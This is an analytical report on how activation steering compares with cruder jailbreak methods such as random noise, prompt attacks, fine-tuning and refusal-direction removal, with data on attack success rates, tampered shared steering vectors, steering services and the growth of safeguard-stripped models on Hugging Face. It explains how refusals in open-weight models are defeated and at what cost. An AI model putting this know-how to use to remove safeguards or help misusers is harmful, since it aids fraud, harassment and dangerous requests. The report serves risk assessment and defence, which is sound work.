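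This evidence is weak because the two models had different training, there were only 15 problems and five runs at each noise level, and most of the failures were unfinished solutions, not wrong answers. Still, it suggests that a compliance rate under noise overstates how much useful help a misuser gets.

Another experiment may explain why refusals are so fragile. Shahani and Scheutz trained several copies of Gemma 2B on school mathematics, some for longer or on more varied problems than others. More training helped at first, but under heavy noise all the copies fell to about the same level. They infer that behaviour added late in training, which usually includes refusal, is easier to disturb than behaviour learned earlier. That is plausible, but they present it as a finding about safety training when the experiment involved only mathematics.

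### What counts as a success

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) report by far the highest success rate in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*. Random perturbation eventually got each of six open-weight models to give a harmful answer to every one of 100 requests, usually within 20 tries but in the worst case after 160. Korznikov and colleagues used the same 100 requests, and their random directions succeeded about 5% of the time, but much of the gap comes from what each team counted.

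| | Korznikov and colleagues | Shahani and Scheutz | Dubey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes (parameters) | 3 to 70 billion | 2 to 27 billion | 1.5 to 9 billion |
| Rate reported | Share of all answers that are harmful | Share of all answers that are harmful | Share of requests with at least one harmful answer |
| Judge | Qwen3 8B | Llama Guard 2 | Claude Opus 4.6, with harmful verdicts checked by hand |
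| Broken or repetitive text | Always counts as safe | May count as harmful | Counts as harmful if the repeated content is harmful |

Suppose that each try has a 4.6% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − 0.046)ⁿ

which is 61% for 20 tries and 99% for 100. A model can therefore give a harmful answer only one time in 22 and still, with enough tries, give one to almost every request. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a guide, but the steering experiments contain a hint that it is roughly right. To check their judge, Korznikov and colleagues took one answer to each of the 100 requests that it had labelled harmful, all from Llama 3.1 8B under random steering. So every request had produced at least one such answer. People who reviewed the answers agreed with 94 of the labels.

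This check covered only the answers that the judge had labeled harmful, so it shows that few of those labels were wrong but not how many harmful answers the judge missed. The rule that broken or repetitive text always counts as safe also lowers the rate, so 4.6% is probably too low. Llama Guard 2 may instead overstate the rate, because it can mistake incoherent text for harmful text. Shahani and Scheutz acknowledge this problem, and in response they limited the noise to levels that left the output readable and checked answers themselves.

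The six models in the perturbation study also differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests when nobody attacks them. Dubey and colleagues put each request to the unperturbed models 20 times. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer at least once to 8% of the requests, GLM-4 9B to 56%, and Mistral 7B to 99%. Perturbation raised Mistral's figure to 100%, only one percentage point more than a person could get by repeating the requests. Llama's rise from 8% to 100% is much stronger evidence that random perturbation breaks refusals.

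The requests vary in how much harm an answer could do. Dubey and colleagues also ran several targeted attacks, none of which had a higher success rate than random perturbation on any model, and they give examples of requests on which only random perturbation worked. These include requests for text harassing an LGBTQ+ colleague and instructions for a school shooting, but most are for personalised medical or financial advice, such as a treatment plan for somebody with schizophrenia. A developer may well want a model to refuse to give such advice, but it is much less dangerous than help with a shooting. JailbreakBench gives every request the same weight, so a success rate on it doesn't show how much harm the answers could do.

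### How high the baseline is

A person who can disturb the activations of an open-weight model with up to about 10 billion parameters can probably get some harmful answer to almost any request on a standard test set. They don't need to understand the model, and they don't need much computing power. In Dubey and colleagues' tests, the first success typically came within a minute on a single data-centre processor. The premise that crude methods already work holds for most models of this size, in the weak sense that these methods can eventually get an answer.

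The baseline for a single attempt is much lower. An untuned random direction gets about 5%. Well-chosen noise gets 16 to 32% on six of the ten models in the noise study, and close to nothing on Qwen2.5 7B. A composite of random directions gets 50 to 63% on the two models where it worked best. The right baseline for a given person depends on how much effort they would put in before turning to a better tool, so the definition of marginal misuse capability holds budget and skill fixed.

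Repeated tries also leave the user to pick out the useful answers. Anyone can tell whether a scam email reads convincingly, but checking a technical procedure takes someone who could recognise a wrong step. Undisturbed models already made such mistakes in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and disturbed models probably make more. Crude methods therefore already work better for fraud and harassment than for technical harms, and for technical harms they work better for experts than for novices.

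None of the three studies measured whether the harmful answers were correct, so it remains unproven that crude methods produce useful ones. Large models are also mostly untested, since only one study included a model above 27 billion parameters.

Even so, random noise can already make small models comply occasionally, so a steering method that only does the same adds little. To add misuse capability on these models, a method would have to succeed on the first attempt where noise needs twenty, work on many requests without a new search for each, or leave the model's answers more accurate than noise does.

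## Who has the access that steering requires

The second premise is that the people who could use steering could also use crude methods. For random disturbance this is nearly true by definition, because adding a random vector and adding a steering vector are the same operation with different numbers, and both require write access to the model's activations. Flooding a model requires only the ability to send it text, so anyone who can steer a model can usually flood it too. The remaining questions are who has write access and whether anyone without it can gain from steering.

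### Access in each kind of deployment

| Deployment | Who can write to the activations | Crude methods open to an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | The company | Flooding |
| Hosted open-weight model | The host, and anyone who downloads the weights and runs their own copy | Flooding; random disturbance on their own copy |
| Model run locally | The user | Flooding and random disturbance |
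| Steering offered as a service | The provider, and customers within the provider's limits | Flooding, if the provider accepts long inputs; picking at random from the directions on offer |

Customers of a hosted closed model can't steer it. As Goedecke wrote on his blog in May 2026, only OpenAI could identify or offer steering vectors for its model GPT-5.5. Companies also limit what they give outside researchers. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program*, participants get no unreleased models, and Anthropic doesn't provide fine-tuning through its own interface, though Amazon's cloud service has a preview of it. Someone with only text access can't randomly disturb the model's activations either, so their baseline is the best prompt they can find or write.

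Customers of a hosted open-weight model are in the same position until they download the weights. Running a large model then takes expensive hardware, but the hardware costs about the same whether they add noise or a steering vector. Some hosts let customers upload weights they have fine-tuned themselves, which amounts to indirect write access. But these customers can already fine-tune, and fine-tuning is a stronger baseline than noise for removing refusals.

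Users who run a model locally can change anything in it, so they are limited only by their skill. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes how easy steering has become. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, can load a ready-made steering vector with a single option. People share such vectors for several open-weight models on Hugging Face, and free software libraries handle the rest. Adding random noise to the activations takes a little programming, so some people can steer with someone else's vector but would struggle to add noise. For them, the premise that anyone who can steer a model can also add noise is false. This makes little difference to misuse as long as they can also download a copy of the model with the refusals already removed.

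### Steering as a commercial service

A service that sells steering gives customers write access to a model without ownership of its weights, so it is the likeliest exception to the premise that steering requires owning the weights. The best-documented example was Ember, which Goodfire described as the first hosted interface for this kind of interpretability work. It ran open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B, and its early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a customer with an access key could search for features, edit them, and save the altered model as a variant.

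Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* makes the commercial case for steering. Customers could make replies more concise by degrees, keep separate styles for ten groups of users without maintaining ten prompts, or give a customer-service agent a company's brand voice. The article likens steering to fine-tuning that requires no data or code. It also advertises steering as a way to get a model to engage in ways it previously would not, with the example of a Llama model that discusses its own consciousness at length.

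Goodfire says it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from Ember, filtered both customers' inputs and the models' outputs, and required safety researchers to apply for access to the removed features. Removing features is the weakest of these protections, since features that look harmless, like the "brand identity" one that Korznikov and colleagues used, can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Filtering the output is more promising because it works the same way whichever feature the customer picked. But if the Goodfire service that Korznikov and colleagues tested had the filters Goodfire describes, some harmful answers got past them.

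Ember probably gave misusers little beyond convenience. Anyone could download the Llama models it ran, and a customer could disturb one at random by choosing features without looking at them. The main convenience was not needing their own hardware, which matters more for a 70-billion-parameter model than for a small one. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the interface. Its newer platform, Silico, is for companies that want to understand and debug their own models, and these customers mostly have the weights already. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* invites them to request access, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers.

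In 2024, Anthropic tested something closer to a counterexample. Its Beta Steering API let selected developers strengthen individual concepts inside Claude, a closed model, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*. These developers could steer the model but couldn't download its weights, so they couldn't add noise to its activations. According to Anthropic's sign-up form, they got only a subset of Claude's features, for experimentation only, and had to agree not to use them in production systems or products for customers. If a company offered steering without these limits, customers looking for a cruder method would have no exact equivalent and would have to rely on prompts.

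Other companies have built steering interfaces on open-weight models. In 2026 Ramp, a financial-software company, built a playground called Steer in which users push a model towards a chosen concept. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Ramp began with Qwen2.5 7B, found it unstable, and moved to Google's Gemma 3 27B. Ramp then tested 1,280 configurations to choose which layers to steer and how strongly. A provider that does this saves its users much trial and error, but because the model is open, they again gain only time and money.

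### Whether steering reveals weaknesses to prompts

People with only text access could still benefit from steering research if successfully steering a model showed that some prompt would have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state, which is a reason not to assume that such a prompt exists.

The proof relies on prompts being countable, while activations lie in a continuous space. A model has a fixed vocabulary, so in principle somebody could list every possible prompt. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, and these activations are separate points in that space. Steering shifts an activation off its point, and the result would almost certainly not match the activation from any other prompt.

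To show that the coincidence has probability zero, Mishra and colleagues take the steered activation of one prompt, *A*, and the ordinary activation of another, *B*. They treat the squared distance between the two as a function of the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖activation of B − (activation of A + v)‖²

For transformers built from smooth functions, g is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² − 1 is zero at only two points on the number line. The proof therefore needs only one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, and it constructs one for each case. Randomly initialized weights then have zero probability of producing an exact match, and an earlier result shows that ordinary training doesn't change this. The proof covers random vectors and vectors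 made in the usual way, by subtracting one average from another. It also covers vectors chosen to make the two states match at one token, in which case the states differ at the next token.

The team tested the claim on three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered each with a vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. Then they tried to find a prompt that would produce the same activations, using an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations on all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When the team had the algorithm choose the nearest token at each position instead, it mostly returned the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as it would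 without steering.

The algorithm only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so the team also tried longer, many-shot prompts with up to 64 examples. Llama 3.2 1B began to answer harmful requests at 32 to 64 examples, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

That experiment supports the theorem, but an attacker needs only similar behaviour, not identical activations. Suppose prompts could produce only whole-number activations, any activation above 10 led to a harmful answer, and steering moved the model from 3 to 12.4. No prompt could produce 12.4, but one that produced 11 or 15 would also get a harmful answer. Mishra and colleagues leave for later work how close a prompt can come to a steered state. In another test, they put a steered answer into the prompt and told Llama 3.2 1B to copy it. The model reproduced the text word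 for word, but its activations still didn't match those of the steered model. Copying is useless as an attack because the attacker must already have the answer, but it shows that different internal states can produce the same output.

Better support for their warning comes from a direct comparison. They put 572 harmful requests to seven models with no attack, with a very simple attack through the text, and with steering. The figures are the share of requests that the models did not refuse:

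| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

On five of the seven models, the text attack came within about 6 points of steering or slightly beat it, so someone who could already use it would have gained little from steering those models. The exception is the model in the last row, which was trained to refuse while its activations were deliberately disturbed, a method called latent adversarial training. This training stopped the text attack completely but hardly stopped steering. An evaluator who steered this model and concluded that its users could get the same answers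 by prompting would have been wrong, at least about this prompt, though a better text attack might have worked.

These rates are probably too high in absolute terms. Mishra and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including irrelevant or useless replies. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.7% with no attack. Shahani and Scheutz, who used a classifier and different requests, measured 1% for the same model. The text attack also requires control over a part of the conversation that some hosted services reserve for the model, so not everyone with text access can use it.

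White-box access to open models has nevertheless helped people find prompts that also worked on other models, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues note in their survey of earlier attacks.

### When the operator steers

Steering can also help attackers who can't steer a model themselves, if the company running the model steers it. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which a developer adds a fixed steering vector to make a model more useful. The attacker can't see or change the vector and only sends prompts.

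The experiments used two steering vectors on each of three models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The "compliance" vector was meant to stop the models from refusing harmless requests. It came from 100 harmless instructions, each with one reply that began as a refusal and one that began by complying. The other vector encouraged replies in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and came from 400 examples with and without an instruction to use JSON.

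Both vectors had the effects the developer would have wanted. On 100 harmless requests, the compliance vector reduced refusals from 9 to 6 for Llama 2, from 2 to 0 for Llama 3, and from 18 to 1 for Gemma. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The vectors also made the models less safe. Xiong and colleagues put 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, directly to the models. With the compliance vector, Llama 3's attack success rate rose from 2% to 38.5%, while the model refused only two fewer harmless requests. With the JSON vector, Llama 2's attack success rate rose from 0% to 11.5%.

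The team then added automated jailbreaks, in which a program keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model answers. On Llama 2, steering made all three of the programs they tried more successful:

| Jailbreak program | Requests | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 88.75% | 95% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |

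The difference between 10% and 14% is only two answers out of 50 requests, so the JSON results for PAIR and TAP are weak evidence by themselves. The CoP result is much stronger evidence.

The compliance vector was benign only in that its examples were harmless. It represents the difference between refusing and complying, so it isn't surprising that adding it also made the models comply with harmful requests. The JSON result is more interesting because an answer's format has no obvious connection with safety. Some of that effect may come simply from disturbing the activations, since the 11.5% on Llama 2 falls within the 1 to 13% that Korznikov and colleagues got from random directions, though on other models. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

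Xiong and colleagues offer a simple explanation for how a harmless vector can do this. Suppose that a model refuses when a score for harmfulness, calculated from the activation *h* with some fixed weights *w*, is above zero. Adding a steering vector changes the score to

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

Steering with *v* changes the score unless *v* is perpendicular to *w*. In a hypothetical case, a harmful request scores 3 and a formatting vector lowers the score to 1. The model still refuses, but a jailbreak that lowers the score by a further 2 now succeeds, when it would have failed without the vector. Steering can therefore look safe in a test with direct requests and still help an attacker.

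Some of their measurements fit this account. The steered and unsteered models differ most in the first few tokens of a reply, which usually determine whether a model refuses or answers. Either vector moved about 60% of the harmful requests to the harmless side of a dividing line in a two-dimensional map of one late layer. Such maps distort distances, so the exact percentage means little.

The user's methods have stayed the same, but the model has become easier to misuse. The second premise doesn't cover this case because it concerns only people who steer. However, an operator can cause the same problem without steering. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. An operator who would otherwise have fine-tuned the model might have done similar damage, so the harm attributable to steering is smaller than a comparison with the unaltered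 model suggests.

It also matters how many operators steer their models. Goedecke thought in May 2026 that Anthropic simply trained a model when it wanted different behaviour. The following month, Anthropic published plans that included steering a public model, Claude Fable 5. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic intended to make the model's answers less effective when users asked for help developing frontier language models. It would do this without telling the user, through methods such as modified prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

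Researchers objected strongly, mostly to the secrecy. The next day, Anthropic said it would instead pass such requests openly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now calls the earlier plan the initial version of the safeguards. The episode shows that a leading company considered steering practical enough for a public model, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic ever steered that model, since steering was only one of the methods it listed.

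Xiong and colleagues recommend that operators test the steered model for safety before release, and again whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on. They also tried building the vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests to preserve refusals of the harmful ones. In preliminary results, this did less damage than the ordinary compliance vector and kept the benefit on harmless requests.

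### Shared steering vectors

An operator who downloads someone else's vector also risks getting one that has been tampered with. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that a vector can have its advertised effect and also suppress refusals. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for four harmless purposes: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lower case and using bold text. With the tampered vectors, the models answered 20 to 55% of 100 harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with untampered vectors for the same purposes. Three AI judges classified the responses by majority vote and counted incoherent ones as safe, so incoherent text doesn't explain the increase.

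On harmless requests, the tampered vectors had their advertised effect about as often as the untampered ones, with a difference of at most 11 points. Someone who downloaded a vector for Spanish and tried it on ordinary questions would notice nothing wrong. Recalculating the vector from the example texts that came with it wouldn't reveal the tampering either, since the tampering was in the texts. An AI auditor that read those texts flagged only 17 of 960.

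The attacker needs white-box access to a copy of the model, but the person who loads the vector may be running a service to which the attacker has only text access. Steering is more reliable here than undirected disturbance, because operators have an obvious use for a vector that makes a model answer in Spanish, but few would install a vector of random numbers. An attacker might also get this result with a fine-tuned model, since operators who trust strangers' vectors may trust strangers' models too, and researchers had already shown that tampered training data can make a model less safe. Aidakhmetov and colleagues acknowledge that people share far fewer vectors than models, which gives attackers fewer opportunities. They tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and didn't test whether a vector made for one model works on another.

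The defence they propose is to remove from a downloaded vector whatever part of it points along the direction that controls refusal. If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

For example, if v = (5, 2) and r̂ = (0, 1), then v · r̂ = 2 and the cleaned vector is (5, 0). The part that produces the advertised effect remains as long as it doesn't lie along r̂. In the experiments, cleaning removed about 82% of the added attack success on average and changed the advertised effect by no more than 9 points. A user could instead reject any vector that aligns too closely with r̂. When this rule was tested on the case where tampering had worked best, even tampered vectors designed to stay within the limit regained no more than 9% of the original gain.

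Both defences require the user to estimate r̂ from a set of harmful and harmless requests. Before deploying the vector, the user can also run the same harmful requests with it switched on. Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend this check because tests on harmless requests don't reveal the tampering.

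## Removing refusals: how much cheaper steering research made it

People with access to a model's weights could remove its refusals by fine-tuning before anyone published a way to do it by steering. A steering method helps them only if it works better than fine-tuning or takes less money, time or skill. The best-documented case comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models depended on a single direction in the model's activations. The models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

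When the team removed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, asked to list three physical benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't because yoga can be dangerous. The team also made the removal permanent by changing the weights, which produces a modified model that other people can download and run without knowing anything about steering.

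### Success rates compared with older attacks

Arditi and colleagues tested six of the modified models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and compared the results with those of older, prompt-based attacks. General attacks use the same text for every request, while prompt-specific attacks search for new text each time. Every model had its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), except in the last column.

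| Model | No attack | Best general alternative | Best prompt-specific attack | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 20.0% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 13.0% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 15.2% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 73.3% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
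| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 42.2% | 54.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The method's marginal misuse capability depends heavily on the baseline. On Llama 2 7B with its system prompt, the method adds 22.6 points for somebody who knows no other attack and 2.6 points for somebody who knows the best general one. It adds nothing for somebody who can run the best prompt-specific attack, because that person could already get 34.5%. Combining the two might do better, but the team didn't test that. On Qwen 7B, the gains are 72.2 points, 5.9 points and zero. With only 159 requests, chance could easily produce differences of 2.6 or even 5.9 points.

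On the two larger Llama 2 models, removing the direction did worse than the best general alternative. The only large gain over every listed attack was 23.5 points on Qwen 72B. That figure may be too high because there is no result on the 72B model for the prompt-specific attack that worked best on the smaller Qwen models.

The table compares success rates but not costs. A prompt-specific attack requires a new search for every request, while a modified model needs no further work. Someone with hundreds of requests and a small budget could therefore benefit from modifying the model even where the success rates are equal.

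### Why the system prompt mattered

Llama 2 7B's success rate rose from 22.6% to 79.9% when the team left out the system prompt, while Qwen 7B's fell slightly. Llama 2's default prompt contains fairly long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The team first suspected that this difference explained the results, but giving Llama 2's prompt to two of the Qwen models lowered success rates only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B model.

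They then tried 12 system prompts on both 7B models. Llama 2 averaged 30.0% (standard deviation 23.3 points), and Qwen averaged 76.7% (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts more closely than Qwen does, even without its refusal direction.

Anyone who can remove the direction controls the model and can also leave out the system prompt, so 79.9% is a more realistic figure for them than 22.6%. The difference between 79.9% and the older attacks' 20.0% or 34.5% doesn't measure added capability, because those attacks had to overcome the system prompt and the team doesn't report how well they work without it. Fine-tuning is a better baseline for somebody who has the weights.

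### Fine-tuning as the baseline

Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which took about ten minutes on one data-centre processor. Llama Guard 2 classified 92% of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests as harmful, compared with 85% when the direction was removed instead and 3% for the original model. Removing the direction therefore had no advantage over fine-tuning in success rate.

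Both methods did far better than noise. Shahani and Scheutz, using the same classifier as judge, got at most 32% from Llama 3 8B by adding noise, although the two experiments differed in other ways. This is evidence that steering achieves more than crude methods do, at least when the user makes only one attempt per request. Steering may still add no misuse capability, because fine-tuning could already do what noise could not.

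The new method saved less than $200 on a 70-billion-parameter model. The team estimated that removing refusals from a model of that size would cost less than $5 in computing, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning removed most of the safeguards for under $200. There was little to save on small models. Finding the direction took about five minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters. In another experiment the paper cites, 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card were enough to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request.

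The larger saving may have been in the work of preparing data. Fine-tuning required harmful answers as well as harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues say that assembling a good set takes "non-trivial effort". Their method needed only the requests. But they had generated their own harmful answers with Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, which seldom refuses, so the obstacle was already small for anyone able to run two models. People have also shared such data. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Hugging Face had 559 datasets that either contained harmful material or left out refusals and similar content.

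### Effects on general ability

Removing the direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. Across the 13 models and most of the tests, the average loss was below 1%. The main exceptions were Yi 34B, which lost a little over a point on two tests, and Qwen 7B, whose score on the mathematics problems fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

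All 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B answered that there was no conclusive evidence that UFOs were alien ships, while the modified model gave possible reasons for a cover-up.

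The modified Llama 3 70B lost 0.4% of its accuracy in school mathematics, and the modified Qwen 7B lost 13%. Nikolić and colleagues, who used the same measure for jailbreaks, found that some prompt-based ones reduced accuracy by more than 90%. The comparison is loose, because they tested questions that the models had been refusing, while the modified models were tested on harmless questions. Still, it suggests that a modified model could give more correct answers than a prompt-based attack with the same success rate. Fine-tuning also preserved most of a model's accuracy in Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, so people who can fine-tune probably don't gain this advantage.

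### How far the bar fell

In their ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards from open-weight models. They argue that it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing such models, since people already knew fine-tuning could do the same. This was a fair assessment of the method on the evidence available in 2024, but it doesn't account for what others might build on it, and the skill required dropped later.

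Until November 2025, removing refusals required a working knowledge of how language models operate, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Then an automated tool based on this line of research reduced the work to a single command. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) that a job for a senior data scientist had become something anybody could do with a $400 laptop. This can be true only of small models, because a laptop at that price can't run large ones.

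10a Labs, a security research group, looked for models on Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, by any method. Not counting repackaged copies, people published about 89 of these models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people or groups who had produced at least one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. One of them used the tool on 72 base models in 79 days.

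The tool can't account for the whole increase. It produced about 54% of the new models in early 2026, which would be about 180 of the 338 a month. The remaining 155 or so are still well above the earlier average of 89, so production by other methods had grown too. The split is approximate because the dataset doesn't record how makers removed the safeguards from about a fifth of its models.

It is also uncertain how much steering research contributed to the drop in the skill required. Somebody could have written an equally simple program for fine-tuning, and the computing for that was already cheap. But a program that needs no harmful answers and no training run is easier to automate, and people evidently prefer the new method. WYSU reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models made this way in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, and that they now outnumber those made by all other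 methods. Without the new method, people would probably have made some of these models by fine-tuning.

### More than one refusal direction

Later research also complicates the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including requests for hate speech or help with crime, incomplete requests, and requests that assumed the model had a body. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

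When the team tested all kinds of request together, removing the direction for one kind usually left most refusals in place. On Gemma 2 9B, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14.1% of refusals. However, removing a single direction that represented all the kinds stopped 81.1% on Gemma, 87.1% on Qwen 7B and 69.5% on Llama 3 8B. The team explained this using sparse autoencoders, which showed that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features mostly affect how the model words a particular kind.

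Refusal is therefore more varied than the 2024 result suggested, but a single direction can still remove most of it. Some of the refusals that remain hardly matter for misuse, such as when a model explains that a question is incomplete. Joad and colleagues also cite other groups who have separated recognising harm from refusing, or found several independent directions that affect refusal. Their own experiments covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they make no claim about larger ones.

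*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) finds that abliteration, a common nickname for this kind of removal, isn't uniformly harder on newer models, despite the extra complexity. Its author notes that versions without refusals were already public for nine of the ten models in the study, but that argument depends on what is already public, which changes over time.

### How many modified models there are

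Modified models were common before 2024. Lin and colleagues used a program that traces how models derive from one another and from shared datasets, and identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face without effective safeguards. The earliest appeared in March 2022. Hugging Face gained 42 more in April 2023, more than a year before the single-direction paper, and 872 in March 2025.

Besides models whose refusals were removed, these figures include compressed copies and models that never had safety training. One model that never had safety training, the original Mistral 7B, had almost 20 million downloads, the most of any model on the list. 10a Labs counted more narrowly and found 3,471 modified models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. The 6,000 models in the NPR story therefore probably include many copies too.

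Most of the modified models comply with harmful requests, as their makers intended, though not always. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of models on 55 harmful prompts and found that those without safeguards answered without refusing 69% of the time, compared with 23% for ordinary models. Sokhansanj reports compliance rates of about 80% for modified models and 19% for unmodified ones, and found no clear relation between a modified model's size and its compliance. Neither comparison separates models by how they were modified, so neither can show whether steering research has made modified models more compliant than fine-tuning would have.

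These models stay available because other people copy them. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, often on other accounts and in formats suited to home computers. Someone using a copy gains nothing directly from a cheaper way of removing refusals, but may benefit indirectly, because cheaper removal makes it more likely that somebody will soon publish a modified version of each new model.

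Some people don't need to run a model themselves. SC Media, a trade publication, reports that one company offers browser access to open-weight models with their safeguards removed. The company says it wants to help security teams imitate attackers. 10a Labs describes another company that charges $0.20 per million input tokens for such a model. With services like these, somebody with only text access needs almost no skill to use a model without safeguards. Companies could also have offered fine-tuned models this way, but a cheaper method of removing refusals makes it easier to keep up with new releases.

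### Evidence of criminal use

There is clear evidence that criminals use models without safeguards. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions. They also identified 52 web applications built on these models for purposes including sexual role-play, hacking and writing malicious code.

It is much less clear that criminals needed steering research. Some of the early criminal chatbots reportedly ran on GPT-J 6B, an older model that had never had safety training, so there were no refusals to remove. But newer models are far more capable, and most have had safety training. For anyone who wants to misuse a newer model, GPT-J is a poor substitute for a version of that model with its refusals removed.

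More recent evidence of use is mostly anecdotal, because people run these models on their own computers, where the developers can't see what they ask. WYSU reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the automated tool to somebody planning scam calls. It also mentions legitimate uses, including security research and law enforcement agencies simulating attacks. Claims in a chat room don't show that the model's answers were correct or that anybody acted on them.

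Tests and demonstrations have a similar limit. In April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, showed members of Congress how models produce harmful answers with their safeguards removed (NCITE, 2026). CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* reports an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on such models in a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse. Both are good evidence that removal works, but neither compares these models with fine-tuned ones.

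The best evidence on whether easier removal has led to more misuse comes from public software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards, and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. An AI model classified the applications and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the percentage is uncertain. The figures also cover only code people chose to publish and don't show how many people used each application.

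The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, and coincided with improvements in software that installs a ready-made model with one command. 10a Labs concludes that the growth followed how easily developers could install modified models, not how many existed. Developers already had plenty of modified models, so making them easy to run probably contributed more to misuse than producing more of them at lower cost.

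## Whether steering is more precise than cruder methods

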